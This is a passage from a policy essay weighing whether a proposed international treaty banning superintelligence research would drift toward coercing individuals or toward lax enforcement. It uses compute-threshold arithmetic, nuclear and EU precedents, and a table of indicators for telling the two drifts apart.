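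The same arithmetic applies to the sixteen-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters, since better methods would eventually let one chip do the work of sixteen.

| Yearly improvement in training methods | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 | Time until one H100 does the work of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 years | 29 years |
| 30% | 18 years | 11 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
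| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

An authority could respond by lowering its thresholds as fast as methods improved. If methods improved threefold each year, the monitoring threshold would have to fall from 10^22 to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP within five years. A single H100 could do that much computation in half a day. The threshold for clusters would fall to about a fifteenth of an H100, a level that a good gaming card can reach. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary households. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable".

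The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent this. It would restrict thousands of specialists to avoid having to monitor millions of computer owners later. To keep the 10^22 line useful for 30 years, the ban would have to hold improvement below about 17% a year, roughly a seventh of the historical pace on a logarithmic scale. It would also have to prevent sudden discoveries, because one advance as large as the transformer would shrink the hundredfold gap to about fourteenfold.

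Better hardware adds to the problem, which is why the draft also bans research on more efficient AI chips. A critic of long pauses pointed out in 2023 that the price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, even if a ban made hardware about ten times more expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase in around a decade.

Delaying the ban creates a separate pressure toward coercion. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it reasonable to let people keep running existing models, which did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. They warned that once models could do this, a ban would also have to control how people used AI, which would be more invasive. Models have improved a lot since then, so a ban that began now might need those controls from the start.

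Cheaper AI would thus increase coercion even if no state ever left the treaty. It would also make each departure more dangerous by shortening breakout times. If AI stayed expensive, fear of departures would mostly lead the authority to control factories and large data centres, which belong to governments and companies and are hard to hide. As AI became cheaper, the authority would have to focus more on individuals.

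### From coercing states to coercing people

Coercing a state means pressing its government to do something, for instance through sanctions or by sabotaging a data centre, while coercing people means limiting what individuals may do and punishing those who disobey. Stable totalitarianism, in which a regime controls most of its subjects' lives and nobody inside or outside can remove it, is much worse than either.

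The MIRI draft provides for coercing people from the first day. Each member must punish restricted research severely enough to deter it, and must not fund, teach or publish it. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who used to work on restricted topics, though the scientists' own governments could supervise the interviews. The authority could monitor where these scientists work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

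The number of people this would affect depends on how cheap AI becomes. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. An authority that began by tracking 5,000 people could later have to track five million for the same purpose.

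Rules for researchers would also be harder to follow than rules for states. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wants force to be predictable so that people can avoid it. A government can count its chips, but a mathematician may not know whether a new idea would "significantly increase model capabilities", which is part of the draft's test for restricted research. The authority that answers questions about the boundary could also move it. Yudkowsky accepts that predictable laws can still be unjust, and his example is a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest. Unlike the peasant, a scientist under unclear rules might not know how to stay out of trouble.

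The authority in the MIRI draft would have no police force or army of its own. National governments would enforce the research ban, so the most likely abuse is by a government that already mistreats its critics. It could accuse an academic who criticizes it of restricted research, question the academic's colleagues and claim to be carrying out an international duty. It could do all this even if the authority's powers never grew.

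Much more would have to happen before the world became totalitarian. Governments would have to use the ban's surveillance for purposes unrelated to AI, and democracies would have to stop removing leaders who did so. The major powers would also have to put their armed forces under common control or stop competing with one another. An authority that feared withdrawals would mainly have a motive to seek common control, since a state without its own forces could not leave. That fear would give it no obvious reason to censor novels or cancel elections, although officials who could already watch people might have other reasons to do so.

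People can normally escape a bad law by moving to another country. The essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a response to Yudkowsky, describes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander in which a world of many small societies has a global government whose only task is to protect everybody's right to leave their own. An effective AI ban would do nearly the opposite for AI researchers, because a country that let them continue their work would defeat the ban's purpose. The MIRI draft offers asylum to people who report violations, but a researcher who wanted to continue restricted work would have no country to move to.

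### The argument that a lasting ban needs a police state

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, one critic argued that an indefinite pause would probably fail within a few decades unless governments created a global police state. The critic gave the example of tax havens, which persist even though most governments would gain by getting rid of them, because a small country can become rich by undercutting the others. The rewards for breaking an AI ban could be far greater, and the necessary computing would keep getting cheaper. The critic called this conclusion uncertain and accepted that a police state would be the better option if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

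Another opponent in the debate guessed that if a global pause worked, there would be a 30 to 40% chance of tyranny, but put the risk of catastrophe from a failure to make AI safe at only 1 to 2%. With those figures, a pause looks much worse than no pause, but that conclusion depends heavily on the low estimate for catastrophe.

Suppose a pause would remove a 10% risk of extinction but carry a 35% risk of permanent tyranny. If there were no risk of tyranny without the pause, the pause would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than about 29% as bad as extinction. If an unrestricted race carried its own 10% risk of tyranny, this threshold would rise to 40%. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 90%, closer to MIRI's view, would favour the pause even if tyranny were as bad as extinction.

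The guess of 30 to 40% also depends on what kind of institution would enforce the pause. Another participant objected that the estimate combined a world body with military powers and an ordinary treaty with inspections by several countries, which are very different possibilities. The opponent replied that an ordinary treaty might work but that global government would very likely be necessary. So the estimate mostly concerns a world government and can't be applied directly to the MIRI draft, which leaves armies and police with its members.

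*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might build a strong enforcement apparatus that makes the world more totalitarian. A short pause might harden into a permanent ban. An exemption for national security might push AI work from civilian companies into the military. The list presents these as possibilities and does not establish how likely they are.

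A temporary pause has become permanent before. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its older reactors, and then decided to close all its nuclear plants. The MIRI draft carries less risk of a hidden extension because its supporters already say it might last for decades. But it has no end date, and it would be difficult to prove that superintelligence had become safe to build, so officials who wanted to keep their powers could always ask for more evidence.

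Supporters of a pause reply that governments have controlled nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons for decades without creating global totalitarianism. One supporter argued in 2026 that controlling large data centres was no harder at the time. This is a good reply to the claim that any worldwide control of technology leads to tyranny, but a weaker one to the worry about a lasting ban. That worry assumes that advanced AI becomes a hundred times easier to make every four years, which has not happened with nuclear weapons.

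A specialist who had advised the US government on export controls for AI chips rejected the comparison with uranium. Uranium's main uses are bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the uranium and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. After months of looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, the specialist concluded that there probably wasn't one. The specialist still supported some export controls and checks on customers, but thought severe controls would be especially dangerous while democracy was weakening in many countries.

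The MIRI draft contains a partial answer to the specialist's objection. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one. Inspectors could therefore prevent large training runs by limiting the speed of those connections, without reading what users typed. This would protect privacy as long as inspectors only had to stop training. If ordinary use of a strong model could advance AI research, they would also need to know what people were asking it to do, and the objection would apply in full.

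### Whether a narrow mandate would contain the authority

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* accepts that the world may need an agency to restrict AI, but argues that the agency's task should be as narrow as possible. It uses the IAEA as its model, and argues that if activists used nuclear inspectors to promote women's rights in Iran, the inspectors would lose their credibility and Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming feminist. People who distrust central power would also more easily accept an agency that could not take on other causes.

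The MIRI draft partly follows this advice by restricting Protective Actions to preventing superintelligence and exempting narrow applications of AI from the research limits. But an agency with this narrow purpose could still need broad powers. If ordinary computers became capable of training dangerous AI, it could have a reason to inspect every home.

After the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme, its board approved a model agreement in 1997 that gave inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. This expanded the agency's surveillance, but each state could decide whether to accept the agreement, and the agency did not gain military forces or start policing other matters. After North Korea left the NPT, proposals to tighten the exit clause made little progress. The nuclear case shows that an authority can gain some powers after a scare without continuing to accumulate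 them. It is weaker evidence about an AI ban, whose members would believe that they could not risk a single failure.

Drafters who wanted to limit powers as well as purposes could set a minimum size below which nobody would ever inspect a computer. That would protect households, but the ban would fail once small machines became dangerous. The drafters would be accepting that leak in advance to avoid the most intrusive form of coercion.

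### Power without a ban

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, since it would gather AI hardware in known places, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that an unrestricted race is much more dangerous. They think perhaps one to ten people would decide how to use superintelligence if a company learned to control it. Those people could gain unmatched economic and military power with little public oversight.

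This argument assumes that someone can control the system, which MIRI considers unlikely with current knowledge. It is mainly a reply to people who are optimistic about control and oppose a ban because they fear tyranny. They can answer that several companies or countries might develop similar systems around the same time and limit one another's power. Anyone who thinks control is impossible has to compare the ban with extinction. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that objections to restraint must deal with the possibility that uncontrolled AI would kill or disempower everybody.

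A ban might also only delay the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project to develop AI among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. A single project run or supervised by the authority that had banned all others would be an obvious target for anyone seeking control of the world. Governments would have decades to design safeguards before then, but the authority could also use that time to entrench itself.

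### Whether rival powers would check each other

Distrust between the United States and China could protect other countries from a world government. Under the MIRI draft, each could block the other with its veto in the Executive Council, and neither would willingly give the other command of its armed forces. If one wanted to use the ban as an excuse to dominate a third country, the other would have a reason to object.

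MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to military alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Such alliances last only as long as the threat does. None of the alliances MIRI cites merged its members into a single state, and several of the partners later fought each other. This history supports the view that the great powers would remain rivals under an AI ban.

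But rivals can restrain each other abroad without interfering in how each governs at home. During the Second World War, the Western Allies did not make the Soviet Union release its political prisoners. Under an AI ban, the United States might ignore China's treatment of its researchers as long as China kept its data centres open to inspection. The two could also agree to respect each other's wishes about how to treat smaller members, which have no veto.

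The comparison with war also gives supporters a reason to accept more coercion. MIRI thinks superintelligence will tempt some leaders and companies too strongly for deterrence to work, so societies that want to survive must make it impossible to build it by unsafe methods. An authority that aims to deter can settle for discouraging most attempts, but one that aims to make them impossible has no natural point at which to stop adding restrictions. Governments at war often restrict their own people. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry during the Second World War. It released them when the emergency passed, but an AI ban might have no event like a surrender to end it.

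Either country could use its veto on the Council to stop the authority from tightening the rules, or from relaxing them once they had been tightened. If both governments agreed to new controls after a scare but could not agree to remove them when it was over, the controls would stay in place. Emergency changes are a partial exception, because they expire after thirty days unless both governments approve them.

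### Why fear of exit might make the authority lax

An authority that fears departures could also become weaker. Punishing a member for a violation may lead it to leave, so the other members might prefer to overlook the offence or even offer concessions, as the United States did with North Korea.

Suppose that a member's departure would do 100 units of harm and that punishing a violation would make departure 10 percentage points more likely. Punishment would then do 10 units of expected harm. If overlooking the violation would do only 5 units of harm, including the bad example it sets, the authority should overlook it. Now suppose that the remaining members could contain the member after it left, so that its departure would do only 20 units of harm. Punishment would then do 2 units of expected harm, which is less than the 5 from overlooking the violation, so the authority should punish.

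The same fear of exit could therefore make an authority harsh towards states it can contain and lenient towards those it cannot. Portugal might face penalties for an undeclared cluster of 100 chips while the United States obtained an exemption for a much larger one. The European Union treated members unequally in this way in 2003, when finance ministers declined to move France and Germany closer to sanctions for breaking the limit on budget deficits. A year earlier they had formally found Portugal in breach of the same limit. Nobody expected France or Germany to leave the union over the dispute, so the case shows that powerful states can receive lenient treatment even without a threat of exit.

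The MIRI draft lets the authority be lenient in several ways. The technical body may allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities that its director considers safe, such as medical technology or safety evaluations, unless a Council member objects. It may also use less intrusive checks at sites that matter to national security. Both provisions are sensible, because they help avoid banning medical software or exposing military secrets. But a powerful member could ask for one exception after another, and the others might agree each time because refusing seemed more dangerous.

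Members might also lose interest as a successful ban made the danger seem less real. They could then cut the inspectors' budget or stop prosecuting researchers without formally leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues foresee another way the agreement could collapse, in which leaders fear a secret project so much that they consider ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### How to tell coercion from laxity

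An observer could distinguish the two kinds of drift by comparing what the authority does over time with what its founders agreed.

| Evidence | Drift toward coercion | Drift toward laxity |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability that the limits allow | Falls below the original level | Rises above the original level |
| Challenge inspections | The Council raises the limit of 20 a year and inspectors use it | The Council refuses well-supported requests |
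| Exceptions to the training limit | The authority cancels old exceptions | The authority grants more and larger ones |
| Monitoring of people | Spreads from AI specialists to students and computer owners | Shrinks, and courts stop imposing penalties |
| Response to a threat to leave | New restrictions on the remaining members | Concessions to the member making the threat |

The compute limit alone could be misleading. Suppose the authority lowered it tenfold over five years while training methods became three times as efficient each year. The rules would look much stricter, but the largest legal run would achieve what had previously taken about 24 times the original limit. An observer would have to test whether the models that people could legally train were becoming more capable.

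The timing of new controls would help show why the authority introduced them. If it tightened hardware rules soon after a member threatened to leave, it was probably responding to fear of exit. If it extended monitoring to smaller computers after researchers found a cheaper training method, it would probably have done so even if no member had threatened to leave. It would also help to compare how the authority treats strong and weak members, because an average could hide harsher treatment of small countries and growing tolerance for the United States and China.

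Some of this evidence might be hard to get. The MIRI draft requires a state that takes a Protective Action to explain it publicly, but reports on monitoring researchers go to the Executive Council. The public would probably learn about an air strike within hours, but the authority could monitor a growing number of scientists for years before anyone outside it knew.
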